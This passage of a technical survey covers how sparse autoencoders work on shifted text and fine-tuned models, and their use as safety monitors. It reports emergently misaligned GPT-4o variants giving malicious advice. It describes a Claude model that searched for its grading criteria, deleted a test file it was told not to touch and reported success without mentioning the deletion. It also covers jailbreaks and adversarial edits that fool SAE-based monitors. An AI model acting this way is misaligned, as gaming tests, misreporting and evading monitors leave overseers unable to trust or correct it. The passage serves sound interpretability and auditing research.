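A value near 1 means the latent matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Fomin classed a latent as a shortcut if it kept less than half its weight. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts in Llama 3.1 8B and 22 in Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give between 7 and 28 shortcuts for Llama. SAE latents also predicted which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for raw activations at the final layer. This supports the idea that accidental patterns have their own latents.

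But inspecting latents can reveal a flaw in a dataset without providing a way to fix the classifier. Removing the shortcuts lowered Llama's AUROC by 0.001 and raised Gemma's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, because the remaining latents carried much of the same information.

Yoo and Skapars had more success by choosing what to keep instead of what to remove. They used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, instead of SAE latents. A language model read examples from both ends of each direction and judged, without seeing any of the new data, whether the contrast would carry over to other kinds of deception. Limiting a probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. A search using labelled examples of the underperformance reached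 0.832 with about 14 directions, so better directions existed but were hard to recognise from their descriptions.

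## A base GPT-4o autoencoder applied to misaligned fine-tuned models

The best evidence that a mismatched SAE can find something important for safety comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied their SAE, trained on base GPT-4o, to conversations with chat versions of the model that had started giving malicious answers. Although both the weights and the text had changed, one of the SAE's latents still tracked the misbehaviour and could be used to cause or suppress it.

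### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can learn to misbehave broadly from a narrow set of bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked a model trained only on bad car-maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly. Its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not become misaligned. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained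 to refuse harmful requests also became misaligned when trained on wrong answers, so the effect isn't just a loss of safety training.

The team asked each model 44 open-ended questions and had another model grade the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts.

The team trained the SAE on the base model because they guessed that GPT-4o had already learned the representations behind this behaviour in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only strengthened them. They also cite the transfer results of Lieberum and colleagues.

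### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The SAE decomposes the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer. It has 2.1 million latents, of which a TopK rule keeps 64 active per token, and it trained on 136 billion tokens. The search for relevant latents had four steps:

1. Run the chat model on the evaluation questions before and after the bad fine-tuning, and compute the change in each latent's average activity, $\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{tuned}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{original}}$.
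2. Rank the latents by this change, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000. Each latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000, by adding a multiple of the latent's direction $d_i$ to the activation at every token. Keep the latents that cause the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent, and check that subtracting them makes the misaligned models behave better.
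4. Read the passages that activate the surviving latents most.

The subtraction in step 1 makes the method tolerant of a mismatched SAE. Both models are chat versions of GPT-4o answering the same questions in the same template, so errors that chat training causes in both models mostly cancel. For example, a latent that is wrongly active on every template marker would get a $\Delta_i$ near zero.

### Villains and sarcasm

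This search found ten latents. The table's last column gives each one's rank when the team compared the models on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the evaluation questions.

| Latent | What it represents, judging mainly from web text | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters | 58 |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic reported speech | 45 |
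| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 47 |
| #89, sarcastic advice | Long passages of deliberately bad advice | 73 |
| #249, understatement | Fiction that plays down what happens | 322 |
| #269, scathing review | Snarky reviews | 316 |
| #274, conflict in fiction | Fan fiction | Not in top 1,000 |
| #340, "what not to do" | The opposite of common sense, described sarcastically | 795 |
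| #401, miscellaneous narration | Mixed genres of text | 573 |
| #573, first-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | Not in top 1,000 |

The toxic persona latent has the strongest effect on misalignment. One of the passages that activate it most is a transcript of German airmen in the Second World War joking about their bombing raids. Steering GPT-4o with it produces answers in the style of a comically evil character.

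The latent seems to keep its meaning in the chat model. In real conversations, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, using another model to label which jailbreaks relied on a persona. The latent's peak activity separated persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93.

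That is impressive for a single latent from an SAE trained on pretraining documents, but the task is narrower than detecting harmful intent, which single latents did badly at in the DeepMind study. The latent is less active on jailbreaks that don't use a persona, so a monitor that relied on it could miss a harmful request disguised as historical research.

### A warning before the behaviour appears

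The change in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the synthetic datasets in the main comparison. It was nearly as informative on a single evaluation question. The team chose the latent using some of these models, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect misalignment from a different cause.

The more useful result for monitoring comes from mixtures of good and bad training data. When 5% of the examples were bad, latent #10 was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The latent therefore revealed a problem with the training data that the 44 questions missed.

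It also became more active in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the 44 questions, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

Latent #10 barely activated in another case. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers written by people, including good ones, sometimes made it slightly incoherent, and some of its answers were graded as misaligned. The team thinks this is a different phenomenon, partly because the bad answers were less malicious and closely tied to incoherence. If so, low activation was the correct result here, but it doesn't rule out every kind of bad answer.

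### Steering and retraining

Subtracting the toxic persona direction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code. OpenAI reports that it worked less well on the model trained on bad legal advice. Steering strongly enough to cause misalignment also sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them off.

A separate test helps explain why fine-tuning strengthens this latent. The team added the latent's direction to the original model, without retraining, and measured how well the model predicted the fine-tuning examples. The loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost all of the good-advice ones. Training can therefore quickly lower the loss on bad advice by making the latent more active, which also produces the rest of the villain's behaviour.

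A little more fine-tuning reverses the misalignment. The model had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after the health advice, latent #10 remained more active than in the original model, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

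Some latents in the same base SAE also became less active during the bad fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 with the largest decreases. Strengthening the latent with the largest decrease brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

This latent shows why labels need checking after a move to a chat model. In web documents, it is most active on instructions and explanations for consumers, but in conversations it is most active at the end of the marker that opens every assistant message, where no other latent is more active. OpenAI therefore calls it the "assistant persona" latent. Someone who kept the web label would see "explanatory content" at the start of every reply and probably ignore it. This fits the feature-drift hypothesis, although OpenAI doesn't report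 what the latent does when the base model reads the same marker.

### Why did the mismatch do so little harm?

The most likely reason is that pretraining text is full of villains and sarcasm, which appear in novels, news reports, reviews and forums. A passage in a villain's voice can run for hundreds of tokens. Such text almost never contains the end of a harmful request inside a chat template, which is where the Qwen SAEs had to represent refusal.

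The dictionary also has 64 times as many latents as the SAEs in the Qwen refusal study and trained on 340 times as many tokens, so it has room for much rarer concepts. Size alone doesn't guarantee coverage, though, as Anthropic's even larger SAE showed for biological weapons.

The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so Wang and colleagues expected the model's representations to stay much the same, which would make an ordinary SAE easier to reuse. They suggest that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

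Finally, the method can work without good reconstruction because it needs only a few useful directions among 2.1 million. The Qwen study instead tested whether a handful of latents could rebuild one particular vector. The GPT-4o paper gives no reconstruction error for the SAE on any chat model, so the SAE could contain the persona latents and still reconstruct conversations badly.

The study doesn't show how much each of these reasons mattered, because it has no smaller SAE and no chat SAE for comparison. Training smaller SAEs on the same activations would show at what size the toxic persona latent disappears. Some evidence suggests that the finding doesn't depend on using a base SAE. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used SAEs for the chat versions of a Llama and a Qwen model and also found latents that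 became more active in emergently misaligned versions.

### What the ranking can't detect

If fine-tuning had created a completely new feature, the SAE would probably have no latent for it, and the ranking would give no sign that anything was missing. Write $e = x - \hat x$ for the reconstruction error. The average change caused by fine-tuning is then

$$\bar x^{\text{tuned}} - \bar x^{\text{original}} = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i + \big(\bar e^{\,\text{tuned}} - \bar e^{\,\text{original}}\big)$$

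The ranking uses only the $\Delta_i$, but a new feature would mostly be in the last term. The top 1,000 would still be filled with the old latents that had changed most, and some of them might even steer the model towards bad behaviour.

Steering against one existing latent removed nearly all of the misalignment in the insecure-code model, so the study probably didn't miss the main cause there. The remaining misalignment in the legal-advice model is harder to explain. It could come from the other persona latents, from the limit on steering strength, or from a feature the SAE lacks. The paper doesn't report how much of the change in activations the SAE fails to capture, but this would be easy to compute. Researchers could also steer the original model with the uncaptured part and see whether it becomes misaligned.

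Wang and colleagues' search was also easier because they knew what to look for. The misbehaviour was prominent, a model could grade it, and suitable test questions already existed. They say a real audit might have none of these advantages. Ranking latents on the fine-tuning data alone partly addresses this problem, since it put the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents in the top 100. An auditor could have found them by reading a hundred descriptions, but testing whether they cause misalignment still required the evaluation questions.

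A large increase in activity also doesn't mean that a latent causes the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank latents by an estimate of their effect instead:

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation at a token of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a particular answer. The score is high if direction $d_i$ is unusually strong in the prompt and makes that answer more likely. The method takes the difference between the scores for a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt, so it needs only one model.

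They tried this on 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice. The top 100 latents included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in activity. The top latent, which is active on heated political argument in web text, increased misalignment by 53%. It was also the top latent for a different problem, a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

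Another advantage of this method with a mismatched SAE is that it uses the latents' directions but not the encoder, so it doesn't matter if the encoder activates too many or too few latents on conversations.

### Anthropic's audits

Anthropic also uses SAEs to check new models for misalignment before release, but it trains them on versions of the chat model itself. For the audit in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, it trained the SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The team checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. The method description doesn't specify the SAE's training text.

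The auditors then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model, much as OpenAI had compared models before and after fine-tuning. On scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, latents for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those whose activity increased most. This suggested that the model increasingly recognised the scenarios as tests. On ordinary chat prompts, the largest changes were mostly in latents for the chat format, which auditors have to filter out to find anything of interest.

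To see whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, the auditors suppressed these latents and some similar directions they had found without an SAE. On one set of 100 scenarios, the unmodified model never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8–9%, while suppressing ten random latents left it at zero. On another set, about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero whatever they suppressed.

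In April 2026, Anthropic described a larger use of SAEs in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The SAE again came from a post-training snapshot, this time at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the description of the method again omits the training text. The team chose latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks, then flagged training transcripts where any of these latents was unusually active. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work while a latent for strategic manipulation was active.

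In the same audit, the SAE apparently missed the model's awareness of a grader. In one training task, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify the tests, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the audited model never mentioned grading in its output. The SAE had active latents for knowingly breaking rules, but the team found none for awareness of a grader.

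An activation verbalizer can invent details, so its descriptions aren't proof. But Anthropic was inclined to trust the descriptions because they were so consistent, and suspected that the SAE was too small to learn the concept. The gap appeared even though the SAE was trained on a snapshot of the model under audit, and the auditors noticed it only because they had a second method to compare with.

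## How unfamiliar and adversarial text changes the latents and the error

An SAE can do badly even on the model it was trained on if the text is unfamiliar enough. Misspellings, archaic verse, familiar ideas in new combinations and adversarial prompts can produce activations unlike those in the SAE's training data. The SAE may then activate the wrong latents, or reconstruct the activation less accurately, which increases the error.

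### Typos in a model trained without them

Text that is certainly new to a large language model is hard to find, because these models train on so much of the internet. To avoid this problem, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained their own small model in *At the Edge of Understanding*. It was an eight-layer version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. A language model wrote the stories, so they should contain practically no typos. Suresh and colleagues also trained an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, using activations from the same stories.

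The unfamiliar text had a chosen share of its words misspelled by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key or changing the capitals. The model processes one character at a time, so a typo can't split a word into unusual pieces, as it can in a model with longer tokens.

The number of different latents active in a passage rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, the layer 6 SAE used nearly 30% more latents than on the clean text. These SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, and the count would be a much less useful signal for a TopK SAE.

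Suresh and colleagues call the extra latents spurious. The label is reasonable for the small model, because the stories still mean the same thing and the SAE couldn't have learned a latent for misspelling from the training text. But they don't examine what the extra latents respond to.

They also combine latent activity and reconstruction error in one number, which they call the energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

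Here $s$ is the median squared error on the training text, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which latent $i$ is active. The logarithm gives rare latents more weight. A latent normally active on one token in ten has a weight of 2.2, and one active on one token in a thousand has a weight of 6.9.

The table shows the average score at layer 6 for four kinds of text.

| Text | Average energy score |
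|---|---|
| Clean children's stories | 527.9 |
| More modern English poetry | 558.0 |
| Children's stories with typos in half of the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Shakespeare scores higher than the misspelled stories, so a change of vocabulary and style can matter more than a lot of typos.

Suresh and colleagues say the SAE also reconstructs poetry and Shakespeare less accurately, but give no separate figures for the error. Taken literally, their formula gives a typical training token a first term of about 1. Nearly all of the 527.9 would then come from latent activity, and a large rise in error would barely change the total.

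### Llama 3.1 8B and successful jailbreaks

The same pattern appears in Llama 3.1 8B, though less clearly. Suresh and colleagues used Goodfire's published layer 19 SAE, which was trained on LMSYS conversations. Putting typos in 80% of the words of the children's stories raised the average energy score from 771.8 to 858.9, but the scores of clean and misspelled passages overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama's training text contained many typos.

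They also misspelled the questions in a multiple-choice knowledge test designed to stay out of models' training data. With typos in 75% of the words, the number of active latents rose by about 10% and Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%. The typos therefore disrupted the model itself, and some of the extra latents may accurately describe that disruption. Others may appear because Llama's tokeniser often splits a misspelled word into more tokens, which gives more latents a chance to activate.

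Suresh and colleagues tested Llama on 9,938 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks. Another model classified 4,571 of them as successful. At the last token of the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated more latents than failed ones. Of the 100 latents most strongly correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful prompts and 5.3 on failed ones. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers picked these latents for their correlation with success.

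A classifier based on the number of extra latents distinguished successful jailbreaks from failed ones with 67.8% accuracy. Guessing "failed" every time would have been right for 54% of the prompts, so the count is somewhat informative but would not detect successful jailbreaks reliably.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks work by pushing the model into unfamiliar states. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because it leaves out ordinary prompts, which would show the normal latent count. A simpler explanation is that the model may already be preparing its answer by the last token of the prompt, and a short stock refusal may take fewer latents to represent than the elaborate story or role-play that a successful jailbreak produces.

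### New combinations of known concepts

A typo makes text unfamiliar by adding something new to it. Text can also be unfamiliar because it combines only common concepts in a new way, as when a prompt asks for a chemical procedure in the form of a bedtime story.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* illustrates this with three concepts stored in two dimensions, with at most two active at a time. The training data pairs concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. In the paper's test, an SAE failed on the missing pair even when its training included the correct answers for the other two pairs.

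Invented numbers make it easier to see why. Let the three directions be 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

An activation $x = (u, v)$ is the sum $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3$, where no amount $z_i$ is negative. If concepts 1 and 2 are active, solving for the amount of concept 1 gives

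$$z_1 = u + \frac{v}{\sqrt3}$$

If concepts 2 and 3 are active, $u + v/\sqrt3$ equals $-z_3$, which is never positive. So a latent that computes this expression and replaces negative results with zero gives exactly the right value for concept 1 on all of the training data.

An activation with 0.8 of concept 1 and 0.6 of concept 3 lies at about $(0.5, -0.52)$, where the latent outputs $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ instead of 0.8. The correct formula for this pair is $z_1 = u - v/\sqrt3$, but the encoder didn't learn it because the pair wasn't in the training data. Including the pair wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a single weighted sum with a cutoff at zero can't match both formulas.

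A linear probe has the same weakness. On the training pairs, $u + v/\sqrt3$ is above 0.5 exactly when $z_1$ is, but a probe that uses this test gives the wrong answer on the new activation.

Sparse coding, an older method, avoids the fixed formula. It keeps the directions but solves for the amounts separately for every activation:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

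A solver typically starts with every $z_i$ at zero and adjusts them all in small steps until the total stops falling. For the activation above, only concepts 1 and 3 fit, with amounts very close to 0.8 and 0.6. Concepts 1 and 2 would require −0.6 of concept 2, and concepts 2 and 3 would require negative amounts of both. The solver needs no earlier examples of concepts 1 and 3 together, because it uses only the activation and the three directions.

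### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

The worked example assumes that the SAE already has the right directions, so any error must come from the encoder. In practice an SAE also has to learn its dictionary, and solving perfectly for the latent activations won't help if the directions are wrong.

To separate the two problems, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* uses artificial activations built from 50 to 10,000 known concepts, usually with ten active at a time. Concept 1 appears only with concepts from one half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the other half in the test for new combinations. The main measure of recovery is the average correlation between each true concept and its matching latent, where 1 is perfect.

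| Directions | How the amounts are found | Correlation with the true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The true ones | Solving for each input | Close to 1 |
| Learned by an SAE | The SAE's encoder | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the same SAE | Solving for each input | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by classical dictionary learning | Solving for each input | About 0.75–0.95, falling to 0.3 with 10,000 concepts |

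Classical dictionary learning alternates between solving for the amounts and updating the directions.

In the middle rows, replacing the encoder while keeping the SAE's dictionary makes little difference, so the paper concludes that the dictionary is the main bottleneck. Many of the SAEs' directions are far from the true ones. The solver does better in some of the supplementary tests, where it improves on the SAE's encoder, especially on new combinations, but a large gap remains.

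TopK SAEs are a partial exception. With 100 concepts, the directions they learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. With 5,000 concepts, the SAEs activated about the right number of latents, but only about 3% of those matched a concept that was present.

This last result is weaker evidence against real SAEs than it seems. The tests across different sizes used only 5,000 training examples, half the number of concepts in the largest test, and classical dictionary learning collapsed there too. Published SAEs train on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. But a shortage of data can't explain the whole problem. In a separate test with 100 concepts and between 100 and 100,000 training examples, classical dictionary learning was nearly perfect after 1,000 examples, while the TopK and standard L1 SAEs levelled off at 0.35–0.45.

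The paper also tests sparse coding on real activations from the small Pythia-70M model and Gemma 2 2B. On eight text-classification tasks, classifiers for Gemma were right 95.8% of the time with sparse coding and a classically learned dictionary, 95.6% with raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. For Pythia, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%.

The ranking matches the one expected from the artificial data, but the differences are small, and the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts. No public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural language, so the failure on new combinations has been shown only on artificial data. Sparse coding is also much slower, because the solver took 200 steps per activation, while an SAE's encoder takes one.

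The solver could still help diagnose a mismatched SAE. If solving with the SAE's own dictionary reconstructs the new activations much better than the encoder does at the same L0, the encoder is the problem. If it doesn't, the dictionary probably lacks directions needed to represent the text, and a new encoder won't fix that.

### Can the SAE warn its user?

A user could compute reconstruction error and the number of active latents on any new text without labels, and treat unusual values as a sign that the SAE works poorly on that text. But the error can rise while the number of active latents falls. In the three-concept example, latent 1 has a value of 0.2, and the latents fitted to the other two concepts are both inactive. The count falls from two to one while the error grows to about 69% of the activation's squared length, so a check for extra latents alone would miss the problem.

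Suresh and colleagues tested the energy score as a typo detector for their small model. They used AUROC to compare it with two scores that don't need an SAE. Entropy measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, relative to how much activations normally vary in each direction.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
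|---|---|---|
| SAE energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The SAE score is the best of the three, but most of its advantage over Mahalanobis distance is on the milder shift, where neither works very well. The two scores were almost uncorrelated on that text, so they may detect different problems and work better together. Suresh and colleagues did not try combining them.

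The score is at least stable. It gave nearly identical results for SAEs trained from three other random starting points, and it flagged mostly the same heavily misspelled passages as unfamiliar when computed from SAEs at different layers.

Choosing a threshold is harder because the best one depends on the kind and strength of the shift, which a user won't know in advance. A threshold two standard deviations above the clean average worked well for typos in 80% of the words, accepting 97.7% of clean passages and catching 99.8% of misspelled ones.

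A high score also doesn't identify what the SAE is missing. It might have flagged the Qwen SAE trained on web text as a poor match for conversations, but it couldn't have shown that the missing concept was refusal.

### Evidence from image classifiers

The most thorough tests of SAEs as detectors of unfamiliar inputs use image classifiers rather than language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (July 2026), Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at several layers of two networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. One was a vision transformer and the other was a ResNet-50, an older convolutional design.

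Their score is the cosine similarity between an image's latents and the average latents for the category that the classifier predicts, averaged over layers. A low score means that the image doesn't activate the usual latents for its predicted category. The score doesn't use reconstruction error or the number of active latents.

They compared this with seven established detectors on eight sets of images from outside the 1,000 categories. On the vision transformer, the SAE method had an average AUROC of 0.924, against 0.894 for the best of the others. On the ResNet-50, it practically tied with the best of them, at 0.896 against 0.893. The baselines are competitive, but most use only the network's last layer. One of them improved substantially when it was also given the middle layers, so part of the SAE method's lead comes from using more layers. The SAE method still did better than that improved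 baseline on the vision transformer.

The SAE method did worst on the images most similar to the familiar categories. On one such set, it scored 0.643 for the ResNet-50, well below the best baseline's 0.725.

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers an explanation. Images very different from the training data are easy to spot because they fail to activate many of the latents typical of their predicted category. Images that are only slightly different activate those latents much as familiar images do.

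Exact lists of active latents aren't a reliable guide in this setting either. Shin and Kim measured overlap with the same ratio that Galichin and colleagues used to compare base and chat models, and found an average of only about 0.09 between two images from the same category. They therefore chose 16 latents for each category and compared each image's position in the space spanned by those latents' decoder directions with the positions of familiar images from that category.

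Adding this measure to 18 existing detectors improved detection of the slightly different images in all 126 combinations of detector and network, but the gains were often modest. On the vision transformer, for example, the score of one of the stronger detectors rose from 0.800 to 0.815. Shin and Kim present the measure as an addition to other detectors rather than a detector to use alone.

Neither method applies directly to a chat model, because both compare an input with the category that the classifier predicts for it. A language model predicts the next token, and the same token can follow text on almost any subject. The difficulty with slightly unfamiliar inputs probably carries over, which matters for safety because a politely worded harmful request is much closer to ordinary conversation than Shakespeare is to a children's story.

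### Small changes to the wording

Some text is unfamiliar because someone designed it to mislead the SAE. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny, deliberate changes to a prompt can greatly alter which latents are active while barely affecting the model's own activations.

Linear probes on the raw activations still recognised the altered prompts' subject or tone almost as often as before. That favours probes for monitoring, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the changes targeted the latents. The result doesn't show how well the probes would work if the changes targeted them instead.

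Li and colleagues also tested harmless rewording on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active latents, but none of the individual latents they tracked switched on or off. They had chosen the latents with the highest and lowest activity on each prompt, so the changes were probably among weakly active latents, as in the paraphrase tests of TopK SAEs by Huang and colleagues. A monitor that checks a few latents for strong activity should therefore be more reliable under ordinary rewording than one that compares whole lists of active latents.

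Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that jailbreaks succeeded less often when SAE reconstructions replaced the model's own activations. The reconstruction error may therefore contain some of what makes those prompts work.

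## Repairing a mismatched autoencoder

If an SAE works badly on new text, its users can retrain it, extend it or adjust part of it. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared six approaches, including a new one that takes seconds and needs no training.

Lim and colleagues changed the text in their tests but not the models' weights. They used the base models GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B and, in one smaller test, Llama 3.1 8B. The new text was web pages collected after the models' pretraining, financial filings, or prompts from HaluEval, a benchmark that tends to make models invent facts. They call the HaluEval prompts "adversarial", but the prompts are not jailbreaks or other attacks. For each of the two smaller models, they repaired a TopK SAE and a transcoder, a similar network that reconstructs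 an MLP's output from its input.

### The faithfulness gap

Lim and colleagues propose that SAEs get worse on new text because the model's activations shift toward different directions. To measure this, they compute the second-moment matrix $M = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$ of the activations on a body of text. The eigenvectors of $M$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the average squared length of the activations along its direction. The $r$ directions with the largest eigenvalues span the "active subspace" for that text.

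The dictionary also has a subspace that it favours. It consists of the $r$ directions along which the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are most concentrated (its top left singular vectors). If $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ is the matrix that projects onto the active subspace for the new text, and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ the matrix that projects onto the dictionary's favoured subspace, the faithfulness gap is

$$\Delta(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F$$

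where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are at right angles.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits how large a gap the change of text can open, for a dictionary that favours exactly the active subspace of the original text:

$$\Delta(\Pi_{\text{orig}}) \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{orig}}}\,\|M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{orig}}\|_F$$

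Here $\gamma_{\text{orig}}$ is the difference between the $r$-th and $(r+1)$-th largest eigenvalues on the original text. If the active directions clearly stand out from the rest, a small change in the activations can cause only a small gap. If the two eigenvalues are almost equal, a slight change can swap their directions, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

The second bound concerns the cost of a gap. Let $\mathcal{L}(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\|x - \Pi x\|_2^2$ be the average squared length that the new activations lose when projected onto a subspace. Then

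$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) - \mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_n}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_n$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues on the new text, and $\gamma_{\text{new}}$ is defined like $\gamma_{\text{orig}}$. The middle expression is the extra loss from using the dictionary's subspace instead of the best one of the same size. Any gap therefore has a cost, and the cost is at most proportional to the square of the gap.

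For example, suppose activations are two-dimensional with eigenvalues 9 and 1, and let $r = 1$. If the dictionary's direction is 30 degrees away from the active one, then $\Delta^2 = 2\sin^2 30° = 0.5$, and both sides of the bound equal $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. Direct calculation also gives a difference of 2, because the best direction captures 9 of the squared length and the dictionary's direction captures $9\cos^2 30° + \sin^2 30° = 7$.

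The bounds apply to projections onto $r$ directions, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations by adding up a few active latents from a dictionary whose directions can span the whole space. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee accurate reconstruction, and the bounds don't cover what any latent means.

### Freeze the encoder, rotate the decoder, refit

The new method, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), tries to close the gap by changing only the decoder:

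1. Run the model on the new text and collect about 2,000 activations $x_i$. Run the original encoder on them to get the latent activities $z_i$.
2. Compute the second-moment matrix of the new activations and put its top $r$ eigenvectors in a matrix $U_{\text{new}}$. Put the dictionary's $r$ favoured directions in $U_{\text{dec}}$.
3. Rotate the decoder into the new active subspace:

$$\widetilde W = U_{\text{new}}\, T\, U_{\text{dec}}^\top\, W_{\text{dec}}$$

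Here $T$ is the $r \times r$ orthogonal matrix that keeps $\widetilde W$ as close as possible to $W_{\text{dec}}$. A standard matrix decomposition gives it directly.

4. Refit the decoder $W$ and its bias $b$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \|x_i - W z_i - b\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{geom}}\|(I - \Pi_{\text{new}})W\|_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\|W - \widetilde W\|_F^2$$

The first term in step 4 is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes directions outside the new active subspace, and the third keeps the decoder close to the rotated one. The expression is quadratic in $W$ and $b$, so a formula gives the exact minimum without gradient steps. In some settings, Lim and colleagues skip step 4 and use the rotated decoder as it is.

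Every latent still activates on the same text and with the same strength, but the direction it adds to the reconstruction changes. For image generators, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a similar repair that also freezes the encoder but fine-tunes the decoder by gradient descent.

GAE took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia. Fine-tuning on 5 million tokens took about 2 minutes for GPT-2 and 12 minutes for Pythia, and the methods that used 100 million tokens took about 39 minutes and 4 hours, respectively. For Llama 3.1 8B, GAE took around 30 seconds, compared with almost five and a half hours for fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens. GAE's times don't include the search for good values of $r$ and the two penalties.

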